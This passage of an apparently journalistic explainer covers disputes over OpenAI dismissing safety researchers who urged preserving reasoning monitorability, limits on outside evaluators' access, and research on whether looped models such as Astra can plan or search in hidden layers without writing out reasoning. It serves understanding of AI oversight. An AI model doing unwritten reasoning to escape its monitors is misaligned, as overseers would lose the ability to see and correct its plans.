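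OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they dispute this and deny having been The Information's source. Their letter urged frontier companies not to pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while those companies rely on it for safety. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders agreed that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI", but gave no details of Astra's architecture.

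Outsiders would struggle to check whether companies kept such a commitment. In October, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to its internal tools and systems similar to what employees have. But the company excluded model architectures from the information its employees should share with METR, according to Hindustan Times.

### What Astra's loops might compute

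Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the theory behind opaque serial depth to infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning before its next token. They cite a result about planning when each action leads to new states with known probabilities. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve this problem in general. More hidden depth eases this limitation, which makes internal search more feasible.

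But the result concerns how depth must grow as problems get larger, not how much planning fits into a given number of layers. The Sokoban agent compared and discarded partial routes with only nine layers per move, though it carried its latent state from one move to the next. An ordinary model with 100 layers may therefore already have room for small searches. The larger Ouro model performs 192 layer evaluations per token, but no published study has shown it evaluating a candidate and rejecting it as a result.

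No published study shows what Astra's loops compute. Its ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning could equally come from search, greater knowledge, or refining a single estimate. To test whether the loops do this unwritten reasoning, OpenAI could run Astra with one loop fewer and record which problems it no longer solves. To detect search, researchers would then have to find competing candidates in the latent states on those problems, change how the network evaluates one, and see whether the network drops it.
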